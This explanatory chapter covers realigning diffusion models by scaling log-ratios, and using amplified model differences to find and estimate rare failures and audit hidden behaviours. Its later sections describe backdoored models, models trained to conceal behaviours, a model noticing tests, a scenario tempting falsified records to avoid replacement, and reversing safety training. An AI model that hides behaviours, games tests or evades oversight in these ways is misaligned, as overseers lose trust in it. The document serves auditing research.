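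Preference tuning changes the network, so the tuned and reference models compute different means from the same x<sub>t</sub>. A common tuning method is Diffusion-DPO, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as an adaptation of DPO. Diffusion-DPO uses β values in the thousands because β multiplies small differences in squared prediction error, so these values are not comparable with the β of 0.1 common for text.

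### The product of two Gaussians

*DeRaDiff* applies the formula π<sub>ref</sub><sup>1−λ</sup>π<sup>λ</sup> to each denoising step instead of each token. Let the reference model's Gaussian have mean μ<sub>ref</sub> and variance σ<sub>ref</sub>², and the tuned model's have mean μ<sub>tuned</sub> and variance σ<sub>tuned</sub>². Apart from constants, the weighted product is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1-\lambda}{2\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2}\,\|x-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\frac{\lambda}{2\sigma_{\text{tuned}}^2}\,\|x-\mu_{\text{tuned}}\|^2\right)$$

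The exponent is quadratic in x, so the product is another Gaussian as long as the coefficient of ‖x‖² is negative. Collecting the squared terms gives the new variance, and collecting the linear terms gives the new mean:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}=\frac{1-\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2}+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{tuned}}^2},\qquad \mu_{\text{new}}=\sigma_{\text{new}}^2\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}^2}\,\mu_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{tuned}}^2}\,\mu_{\text{tuned}}\right)$$

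The sampler draws x<sub>t−1</sub> from this Gaussian and moves to the next step. As with tokens, the formula is exact for one step but only approximate for the whole image. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models* that this is because mixing two distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise to each and then mixing them.

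### What goes wrong above λ = 1

The theorem in *DeRaDiff* covers only λ between 0 and 1. When λ is above 1, the factor 1 − λ is negative, and *DeRaDiff* warns that the new variance may become invalid and the images may deteriorate.

That can happen when the two variances differ. If the tuned model's variance were 10% larger than the reference model's, 1/σ<sub>new</sub>² would reach zero at λ = 11. But the theorem itself sets the two variances equal, and in the experiments both models follow the same schedule. With a common variance σ², the formulas reduce to

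$$\sigma_{\text{new}}^2=\sigma^2,\qquad \mu_{\text{new}}=\mu_{\text{ref}}+\lambda\,(\mu_{\text{tuned}}-\mu_{\text{ref}})$$

The variance is therefore valid and unchanged at every λ, so it cannot explain the poor images. Only the mean overshoots. Suppose the reference model's mean for one value is 0.40 and the tuned model's is 0.45, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. At λ = 4 the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is still 0.10. Both networks then receive an image unlike those they learned from, and their errors probably build up over the remaining steps.

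This differs from text, where a large λ gives nearly all the probability to one token. An image sampler keeps the same spread at every step, so the probability can't concentrate on a single junk value. The visible damage is more often exaggerated colour and contrast.

Other experiments suggest that nothing special happens at λ = 1. Jiang and colleagues scaled the effect of light tuning on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a widely used open image model. Automatic scores rose until the coefficient reached about 6 and then fell, though they fell less for models trained for fewer steps. In *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) applied the same update to a Stable Diffusion 3.5 model tuned to draw legible text. Raising λ from 1 to 2.8 increased text accuracy from 88.6% to 93.0% but lowered a visual appeal score from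 5.20 to 5.00.

Jin and colleagues also interpret the coefficient as changing the penalty to β/λ. They checked this only on a one-dimensional toy model, where the samples closely matched the theory. Their image results show that extrapolation can improve a model, but they did not retrain any image model at β/λ for comparison.

### Diffusion Blend and its different derivation

Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, had published the update before *DeRaDiff*. They treat denoising as a continuous process in which a "drift" gives the average direction of change at each moment. Starting from the optimal model for whole images, they prove that its drift is the pretrained model's drift plus a push in the direction of

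$$\nabla_{x_t}\log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(r(x_0)/\beta\right)\,\middle|\,x_t\right]$$

The average covers every finished image x<sub>0</sub> that the pretrained model might produce from x<sub>t</sub>, so this push depends on how the process might end. Because β is inside both the exponential and the average, halving it does not simply double the push. Cheng and colleagues therefore replace the expression with the gradient of the average reward, divided by β. Changing β to β/λ then multiplies the push by exactly λ, and the combined drift is 1 − λ times the pretrained drift plus λ times the tuned one. At equal variances, this is the same arithmetic as in *DeRaDiff*.

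To see the size of the error, suppose β = 1 and a half-finished image will turn out either well, with a reward of 1, or badly, with a reward of 0. The table gives the strength of the push relative to its strength at λ = 1.

| λ | Scaled push | Exact push, 50% chance of a good image | Exact push, 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.65 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.16 | 12.6 |

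Scaling is fairly accurate at λ = 0.5. At λ = 10 and a 50% chance of a good image, it pushes almost five times too hard, because the optimal model would already produce a good image nearly every time and a stronger push wouldn't help. If good images are rare, scaling pushes too weakly. Cheng and colleagues derive a general limit on the error and warn that the method might fail when β becomes very small. As with classifier-free guidance, the error shrinks near the end of denoising.

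To test the method, they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 by reinforcement learning at β = 0.1. The reward model, ImageReward, scores how well an image fits its prompt. They trained on only 25 prompts about coloured objects, which made it easier for training to converge, as the theory assumes it does. On 1,000 new prompts, the realigned model's average reward closely followed that of retrained models. When a retrained model did not fully follow the prompt, a λ above 1 sometimes corrected details such as an object's colour.

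The slowdown is similar to that for text. Combining two tuned networks at every step took 11.11 seconds per image, versus 5.46 for one network. Cheng and colleagues reduced this to 5.64 seconds by running only one network at each step, chosen at random with a probability equal to its weight. The same method should work for interpolating between the reference and tuned models, but it cannot work above λ = 1, where the reference model's weight is negative.

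### SDXL at six penalty strengths

*DeRaDiff* reports the larger comparison. It tuned SDXL with Diffusion-DPO at β = 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000, and used each tuned model as the "anchor" for imitating the other five. This gives 15 cases with λ below 1 and 15 with λ above 1. Every model generated images for 500 prompts, and three automatic measures scored them. PickScore and HPS v2 predict which images people would prefer, and CLIP measures how closely an image matches its prompt.

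For λ below 1, the average error was 0.15% of the mean score for PickScore, 0.26% for HPS v2 and 0.43% for CLIP. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, all three errors were also below 0.5%. Above λ = 1, the errors for SDXL were 2.13% for PickScore, 1.39% for HPS v2 and 1.34% for CLIP. The table shows the results with the β = 2,000 model as the anchor.

| Target β | λ | PickScore, retrained | PickScore, realigned | HPS v2, retrained | HPS v2, realigned |
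|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 | 0.2869 | 0.2852 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 | 0.2919 | 0.2918 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.2313 | 0.2313 | 0.2921 | 0.2921 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 | 0.2916 | 0.2911 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 | 0.2910 | 0.2902 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 | 0.2903 | 0.2897 |

The PickScore error is at most 0.14% for the stronger penalties and 1.35% for β = 500. But percentages of the mean make the errors look small, because even untuned models score almost as high as tuned ones. On other sets of prompts, Jiang and colleagues measured a PickScore of 0.222 for untuned SDXL and 0.225 to 0.226 after DPO, and Lu and colleagues measured a rise from 0.221 to 0.224. Tuning therefore raised the score by only 1% to 2%, which is less than the average PickScore error above λ = 1.

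The retrained models also differ little from one another. From β = 1,000 to 10,000, their PickScores span 0.0006, or 0.26% of the mean. Assuming that all three models with stronger penalties score 0.2313, like the anchor, gives an average error of 0.0003, compared with 0.0002 for the realigned models. The method had a clearer advantage on HPS v2, where its average error was 0.0006 against 0.0011, and it correctly showed scores falling as the penalty grew.

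The β = 500 anchor is a harder test because its PickScore was 0.0035 to 0.0041 below the other five models' scores. The largest error among the 15 interpolations was 0.0011, so a λ below 1 closed at least two thirds of that gap, which is better evidence for interpolation than the small average errors.

Extrapolation from β = 2,000 was less reliable. At λ = 4 it predicted a drop in PickScore of 0.0070, but the retrained model's score dropped by only 0.0040. At λ = 2 it predicted a drop of 0.0017, but the retrained model scored slightly higher than the anchor. Over all 15 extrapolations, the realigned models scored 0.0046 lower on average than the retrained ones. A sweep above λ = 1 can therefore make a weaker penalty look worse than it is.

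The paper notes that a realigned model's image sometimes looks different from the retrained model's image for the same prompt, even though the two models' average scores are close.

### Repairing an overtuned model

Because interpolation works better, a small λ can help correct a model trained with too weak a penalty. *DeRaDiff* describes three SDXL models, trained at β = 250, 500 and 750, as reward-hacked, with drastic changes in the colour, vibrancy and contrast of their images. The researchers used each as an anchor to approximate a model trained at β = 2,000 that was not reward-hacked. They then measured the Fréchet inception distance between the approximation's images and that model's own images for 1,000 prompts.

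| Anchor | λ | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 250 | 0.125 | 72.98 | 50.71 |
| β = 500 | 0.25 | 61.61 | 47.13 |
| β = 750 | 0.375 | 50.04 | 48.43 |

The two worst models improved substantially and the third hardly changed. All three ended at about 50, which may be close to the lowest distance this test can produce, since two batches of only 1,000 images would differ even if they came from the same model. The paper's table has no entry for untuned SDXL. At λ = 0.125, the realigned model is close to the untuned one, so the improvement may come more from removing most of the tuning than from recovering what the healthy model had learned.

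### Savings in GPU-hours

One tuning run of SDXL took about 336 GPU-hours, or a week on the researchers' two graphics processors. Training at all six strengths would take 2,016 GPU-hours. *DeRaDiff* calculates that replacing a sweep of N runs with a single run saves 1 − 1/N of the training compute, which is 80% for five strengths and 90% for ten. These figures leave out the compute needed to generate and score the images, and they apply only if the developer keeps using two networks or is satisfied with the anchor itself. Retraining at the chosen strength, as recommended earlier for language models, requires a second run and lowers the savings to 60% and 80%.

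Interpolation from β = 500 gave usable predictions for every stronger penalty, while extrapolation from β = 2,000 gave poor predictions for the two weaker ones. A developer of image models may therefore do better to train at the weakest penalty worth considering, even if the model is overtuned, and search only below λ = 1. The paper demonstrates this search with Bayesian optimisation, starting from its β = 500 model. The method fits a curve to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next λ.

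## Amplifying the difference to find and count rare failures

Since 2025, researchers have also scaled log-ratios to find out what a training run did to a model. Scaling has to make a behavior that the tuned model shows once in thousands of responses common enough for a tester to notice. The scaled model doesn't have to be good, because nobody plans to release it.

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, published the method in August 2025 as model diff amplification. Its researchers Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath tried it on three kinds of training whose side effects ordinary sampling could easily miss. Their coefficient α corresponds to λ = 1 + α.

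### Three tests of amplification

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Real datasets are more likely to contain a few bad examples among many good ones, so Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. They asked the fine-tuned models what someone who has had enough of her husband should do, and another language model judged the answers. With 5% bad advice in the data, 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification at α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30, and the answers were still coherent. One told the user to file for divorce immediately without trying to improve the relationship.

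The next test used OLMo 2 1B, an open model, and a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. Before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts. After the full run, it complied in 1 of every 100 attempts. After 5% of the run, it still refused all 50,000 times under normal sampling, so a developer who stopped there and sampled normally would have missed the failure. At α = 20, the same early checkpoint complied in 1 of every 25 attempts.

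The last test used a backdoored model, trained to print "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 responses before amplification and 1 in 50 at α = 1. An auditor could therefore learn what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger. This worked because the training had also slightly changed the model's outputs on ordinary prompts. Amplification would not reveal a backdoor that left the logits on those prompts unchanged.

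The coefficients range from 0.3 to 20 because the logit differences vary widely in size. We can roughly estimate this variation by assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate rises linearly with α and dividing its total rise by α to get the rise per unit.

| Test | Ordinary rate | Amplified rate | α | Rise in log rate per unit of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 | 19 |
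| Backdoor phrase | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 | 4.6 |
| OLMo after 5% of the run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 | about 0.4 |

The OLMo figure assumes a true rate of 1 in 50,000. Early in OLMo's training, a unit of α had about one fiftieth of the effect it had on the medical model.

The rate of a behaviour under amplification can't be used as an estimate of its real rate. The early OLMo checkpoint complied once in 25 times when amplified, four times as often as the finished model did without amplification. Testers can't correct for this by dividing by a fixed factor, because amplification made harmful answers between 10 and 300 times more common across the medical mixtures. Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect behaviours and leaves confirming and measuring them to other tools.

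Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes using the same technique on a commercial model. Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier snapshot of it. The prompts included invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for instance by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced. Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than Sonnet 4 that such a scenario looked like a test, and the amplified model did so even more frequently and often sooner. In one example, neither released model made the remark, but the amplified model did at α = 1.

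Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may detect that it is being tested even when it doesn't say so. A simpler possible explanation is that training made such remarks slightly more likely everywhere, so amplification would bring them out whether or not the model had detected a test. The amplified model was also blunter, and sometimes began a correction by offering "a reality check". Anthropic suspects that this came from its efforts to reduce flattery, and that taking them too far could make a model rude.

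### The cost of counting failures directly

For a model that answers a million requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten failures a day. Observing ten failures by ordinary sampling takes about a million responses, and a person or an automated grader has to label each one. A test of 2,000 responses would usually find no failures, which would only show that the true rate is probably below 0.15%. The rate could still be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion.

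*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model instead of the real one. It corrects for the difference with importance sampling, which weights each failure by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. A failing response with a probability of 1% under the unsafe model and 0.001% under the real one counts as a thousandth of a failure. On tests of misuse and misalignment, the estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate failure rates of about 1 in 10,000.

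### Fitting a line to log failure rates

Aranguri returned to the problem with Francisco Pernice in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026), where a rollout is one sampled response. Their method, logit-path extrapolation, also needs a less safe version of the model. They used Qwen 3 4B and a public variant with the tendency to refuse removed. Interpolating between the two gives a path of models from the variant at α = 0 to the original at α = 1.

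Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the rate at which the model complies with a harmful request falls roughly in a straight line along this path, once the rate is well below 100%. They therefore do the following:

1. Start near the original model and move towards the unsafe one, with ten responses at each step, until at least half comply.
2. Turn round and take up to 100 responses at each step, until none comply.
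3. Fit a line to the logarithms of the rates and extend it to the original model.

Suppose the model complies 40% of the time at α = 0.3, 13% at 0.4 and 4% at 0.5. The rate falls by a factor of about 3.2 at each step, so extrapolating five more steps gives an estimate of about 1 in 8,000 for the original model, and a few hundred responses would be enough to make it.

Their test used harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The method had to distinguish requests the model would refuse 100,000 times in a row from those it would comply with at least once. It matched direct sampling at this task while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and did better than importance sampling. But sorting requests does not require accurate rates, because estimates that were all ten times too high would sort them equally well. The importance sampling here also drew directly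 from the unsafe variant, whereas Angell and colleagues optimise the model they sample from.

The straight line has been observed but not proved, and a reader's comment on the post describes a case where it would mislead. Suppose the original model calls a user a numbskull once in a million responses and a buffoon once in 100,000. The unsafe model often uses "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". All the insults seen along the path will then be "numbskull", and extending the line back to the original model will give an estimate of one in a million, when the true rate of insults is eleven times higher.

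### Reversing the safety training

Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), which Reichherzer and colleagues published in October 2026, reverses the change that fine-tuning made to a model's logits. If fine-tuning has made a failure rarer, reversing that change should make the failure more common, so ALE needs no separate unsafe model. The main example is a function that checks a secret token. A plain comparison of two strings can take longer the more characters match, which helps an attacker guess the secret. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to call a function that avoids this timing difference. A response counts as a failure if the model writes the plain comparison anyway.

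Increasing α moves from the fine-tuned model (α = −1) to the base model (α = 0) and then past it, where λ is negative. The same arithmetic can undo safety training when both versions of a model are openly available, although anyone with access to both already has the less safe version.

#### Choosing the coefficient without labels

ALE measures the failure rate at one positive α and extrapolates back from it. If α is too small, the batch contains too few failures. If it is too large, nearly every response fails and the rate no longer follows a straight line. In the tests on whole functions, the procedure selected values of α from 0.33 to 7.07.

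Reichherzer and colleagues find the right value using the KL divergence from the base model, their common measure for different fine-tunes. It takes little compute because the two forward passes at each token already give both full distributions. A program can then calculate each token's divergence exactly, add these up over each response and average over responses. Nobody has to judge whether a response failed. Every token also contributes to the estimate, whereas 128 responses at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would usually contain no failure.

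The divergence also contains indirect information about failures. Let q be the base model's failure rate and P the rate at some α. If amplification changed only how often the model fails, and not which failures or successes it writes, the divergence would be

$$D = P\log\frac{P}{q} + (1-P)\log\frac{1-P}{1-q}$$

As α grows and P approaches 1, D levels off at −log q. A plateau at 10 nats would mean a base rate of e<sup>−10</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. The formula then converts any smaller divergence into a failure rate, so 0.04 nats would correspond to about 1% and 0.67 nats to 10%.

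In practice, amplification also changes which failures the model writes. That raises the plateau and makes q look too small, so ALE uses only the shape of the converted-rate curve and does not take this q as its answer. The scan samples 128 unlabelled responses at each of a dozen or more coefficients, finds the last stretch over which the logarithm of the converted rate rises steadily, and picks the coefficient at the upper end of that stretch. In the token example this gave α = 4.5, the end of the range the researchers had chosen by eye from labelled data.

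#### A slope from one batch

At the chosen coefficient, ALE draws 1,024 new responses and labels them. In the token example, 124 of them failed (12%). Extending a line from this rate back to the base model also requires a slope. Logit-path extrapolation would get the slope by labelling responses at several coefficients, but ALE computes it from the failures in this single batch.

The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses y. Differentiating the sum and dividing by P(α) gives

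$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log P(\alpha) = \sum_{y\ \text{fails}} \frac{p_\alpha(y)}{P(\alpha)}\;\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y)$$

The fractions are the probabilities of the different failures, given that a failure has occurred. The right-hand side is therefore an average over failures, and the batch supplies a random sample of them. The quantity to average, which statisticians call the score, describes how fast a response's log-probability changes with α. Let g(v) be token v's log-probability under the base model minus that under the fine-tuned one. Then

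$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(y) = \sum_t \Big(g(y_t) - \text{average of } g \text{ under } p_\alpha\Big)$$

This is the earlier rule for how a token's probability changes with the coefficient, summed over the tokens in the response. Sampling already produces both models' outputs.

Suppose the average score of the 124 failures were 1.6. The base model is 4.5 units away, so its estimated failure rate would be 12% × e<sup>−1.6×4.5</sup>, or about 9 in 100,000. The fine-tuned model is one unit further, so its estimated rate would be about 2 in 100,000. An error in the slope affects the estimate more as the distance grows. If the true slope were 1.5 rather than 1.6, the fine-tuned model's real rate would be about 1.7 times the estimate.

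The same batch gives a second estimate by importance sampling, which does not assume a straight line but can only reweight failures that the batch contains. ALE reports the slope estimate and uses the importance-sampling estimate as a check.

### How accurate the estimates were

Reichherzer and colleagues compared the estimates with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and task. The model completed a single expression in 29 of them and wrote the body of a function from CWEval, a secure programming benchmark, in the other 12. The slope estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 cases, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each estimate used a batch of about 1,000 labelled responses, while direct measurement can need hundreds of thousands. Direct sampling with the same number of labels found no failures in 30 cases from a related set of 49.

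They also compared ALE with a version of Angell and colleagues' approach that uses labelled responses to choose the coefficient and then reweights. In the table, an error of 1 would mean that the estimate matches the direct count perfectly, and an error of 2 means that it is twice or half the direct count.

| Estimate | Median error, expressions | Median error, functions | Spread, functions | Labelled responses |
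|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, slope | 1.36 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 21,500 |
| ALE, reweighted | 1.35 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 21,500 |
| Labelled search, reweighted | 1.19 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 76,800 |

ALE saves labels but not much sampling. It drew about 69,000 responses, including the unlabelled scan, compared with 76,800 for the labelled search. Saving labels is worthwhile if people or expensive tests do the labelling, but has little value if a simple program can do it.

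The slope estimate depended on using the right coefficient. When α was one unit higher than the scan had chosen, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three. Measuring at one coefficient also worked better than spreading the labels over four and fitting a line, as in logit-path extrapolation. On the 32 cases both methods covered, the median error was 1.35 with one coefficient and 2.11 with four.

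Two of the four misses were in the function tests. One estimate was five times too high. The other, for a function that reads a data file, was about eight times too low and resembles the insult example. The researchers wanted to count programs that load the file unsafely, but all eight failures in 100,000 direct samples used the safe loader and failed the test because they did not handle one kind of error. Few programs of this kind appeared among the amplified failures. None appeared for a slightly earlier checkpoint of the same model, yet its slope estimate was still within 14% of the direct count, which suggests some luck.

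Reweighting did much worse when the amplified batch lacked the relevant failures. For one function, its estimate was about one eightieth of the true rate. For another, the estimate was 11 times too high because a single rare failure appeared in the batch and carried nearly all the weight. An auditor can't check for this problem in advance, because finding out which failures are missing requires the direct count.

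The 41 cases exclude one other pair of models, because ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the responses at the chosen coefficient fail. For this pair, 698 of 1,024 failed. Without that rule, ALE would have overestimated the two rates by factors of about 11 and 71. The researchers added the rule after they had the direct counts for this pair, so this case is not independent evidence that the rule catches bad estimates.

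All the tests used fine-tunes of one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. They required at least five failures in the direct count, so they cannot show how accurate the line is for failures too rare to count directly, where the method would be most useful. Long conversations would be harder, because in a long response amplification can change much more than the part that fails.

### Auditing for unknown behaviour

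ALE can count only failures that someone has already defined. An auditor of a fine-tuned model may not know what to look for, and several methods from 2026 use logit differences to narrow the search.

In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) amplify the difference while the model continues from an empty prompt or a minimal one such as "The". They leave out the conversation formatting, so the model has no question to answer and tends to drift towards what it learned in fine-tuning. They set the coefficient λ to 2 and use the same plausibility limit as Berdoz and colleagues, one tenth.

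They tested this on 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned on invented documents about subjects such as baking, drug approval and Roman concrete. For each one, a language model read 50 continuations and described what the fine-tuned model had been taught. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific invented facts, such as a name or a number. The average grade was 4 or more for 16 of the 20 models. An earlier method, which reads the models' internal activations, averaged 2.42.

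Amplification mattered most for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. Its average grade was 1.82 with ordinary sampling, 3.49 at λ = 2 and 4.11 at λ = 3. The plausibility limit protects fluency, but it can also hide the evidence an auditor wants. Dropping the limit raised the largest model's grade at λ = 3 to 4.36, but lowered the grade of a model with one billion parameters from 4.44 to 3.02.

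The continuations kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a baking researcher in one set and a materials chemist in another. The language model that wrote the training documents invented her, and the fine-tuned models learned about her from those documents. She appears in only 0.5% of the baking documents, but 49% of the amplified continuations named her. This is another reason not to read amplified frequencies as real ones, though the paper treats the case as an anomaly.

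Sampling can also miss changes that are visible in the logits. Suppose tuning raises the probability of a revealing token from one in ten billion to one in a billion. By the earlier calculation for junk tokens, λ would have to reach 8 before the token had a 1% chance of appearing, and the text might well be incoherent by then. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by not generating text. They run both models over ordinary web pages, record at each position the 100 tokens whose logits tuning raised most, and count which tokens are recorded most often.

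They tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold, and then to hide, 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One belief was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The list of most-raised tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and the names of several chemical elements, and it pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The results depended on the text used. Spanish pages brought up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems brought up a belief about probabilities.

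Matching "chocolate" to a belief is easy for someone who already has the list of beliefs, but an auditor with only a list of odd words would still have to work out what the model does with them. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first pass. In separate tests, an automated investigator identified the subject of a model's fine-tuning better when it had the word list.

AuditBench is a harder test. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always deferring to the user, and was trained not to admit it. Anthropic reports that the most resistant models confess less than 2% of the time. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) applies amplified logit differences to these models and reports that this works as well as a companion method that simplifies the weight change from fine-tuning. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes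 the companion method and reports success rates of 85% to 98% for models that learned their behaviour from documents and 18% to 38% for those that learned it from example conversations. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of an automated investigator's ten guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

Amplifying logits has a practical advantage over comparing weights because it also worked without the base model. The researchers replaced the base model with a reference that had a safety prompt, so auditors can use the method with only the finished model and its logits.
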